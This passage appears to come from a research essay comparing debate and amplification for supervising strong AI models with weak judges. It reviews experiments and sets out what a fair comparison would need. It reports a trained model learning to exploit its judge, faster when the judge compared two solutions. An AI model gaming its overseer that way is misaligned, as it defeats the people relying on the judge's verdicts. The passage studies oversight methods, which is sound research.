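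They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. A simpler explanation, at least as likely, is that the models were too weak to write relevant subclaims. The main model had only one billion parameters, and even a version three times larger wrote subclaims that had little to do with the claim above them. Bob couldn't estimate them, and Alice had nothing useful to learn from the result. Amplification would fail in the same way if it relied on such a model for its subquestions. The 2018 experiments avoided this problem by using a hand-written H.

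### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained one model by debate and another by amplification on the same tasks with the same judge. Kenton and colleagues came close with two side experiments that left out Bob, Alice's opponent. In one, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

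In the other test, the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, as H does in Christiano's reward-based amplification. Alice learned to exploit this comparison faster than she learned to exploit a judge who saw one solution. But neither test gave the judge independent copies to question, and Alice wrote every step to win the same verdict. So these tests show that neither short steps nor comparisons protect a judge on their own, but they provide little evidence about amplification.

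A fair comparison would have to hold these things constant:

- The judge: One frozen, weak model would do all of the person's work in both schemes. Amplification asks more of it, so the researchers would also have to match how much it reads and writes.
- The strong model and its computing: Both schemes would start from the same model with the same budget. Kenton's debates used a learning rate four times lower than the baseline, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Amplification took about twice the computing per question in 2018. Equal numbers of training steps would therefore not mean equal cost.
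- The source of the subquestions: In debate, strong models decide what to examine. If the weak judge had to write amplification's subquestions alone, the experiment would mix up the value of an opponent with the value of a stronger questioner. The researchers could run amplification both ways.
- The tasks: They need answers that the researchers can check but the models never see in training. They also need to be too hard for the judge alone and possible to split. A mixture of "Which is best?" questions and totals would be fairest, since debate's advantage in depth applies mainly to the first kind.
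- The effort spent on tuning: Wells and colleagues admit that they worked harder on their debate prompts than on those for consultancy. Such a difference could easily outweigh a gap of two percentage points.
- The measurement: What counts is how often the trained model's own answers are right, over several runs and well past the point where accuracy peaks.
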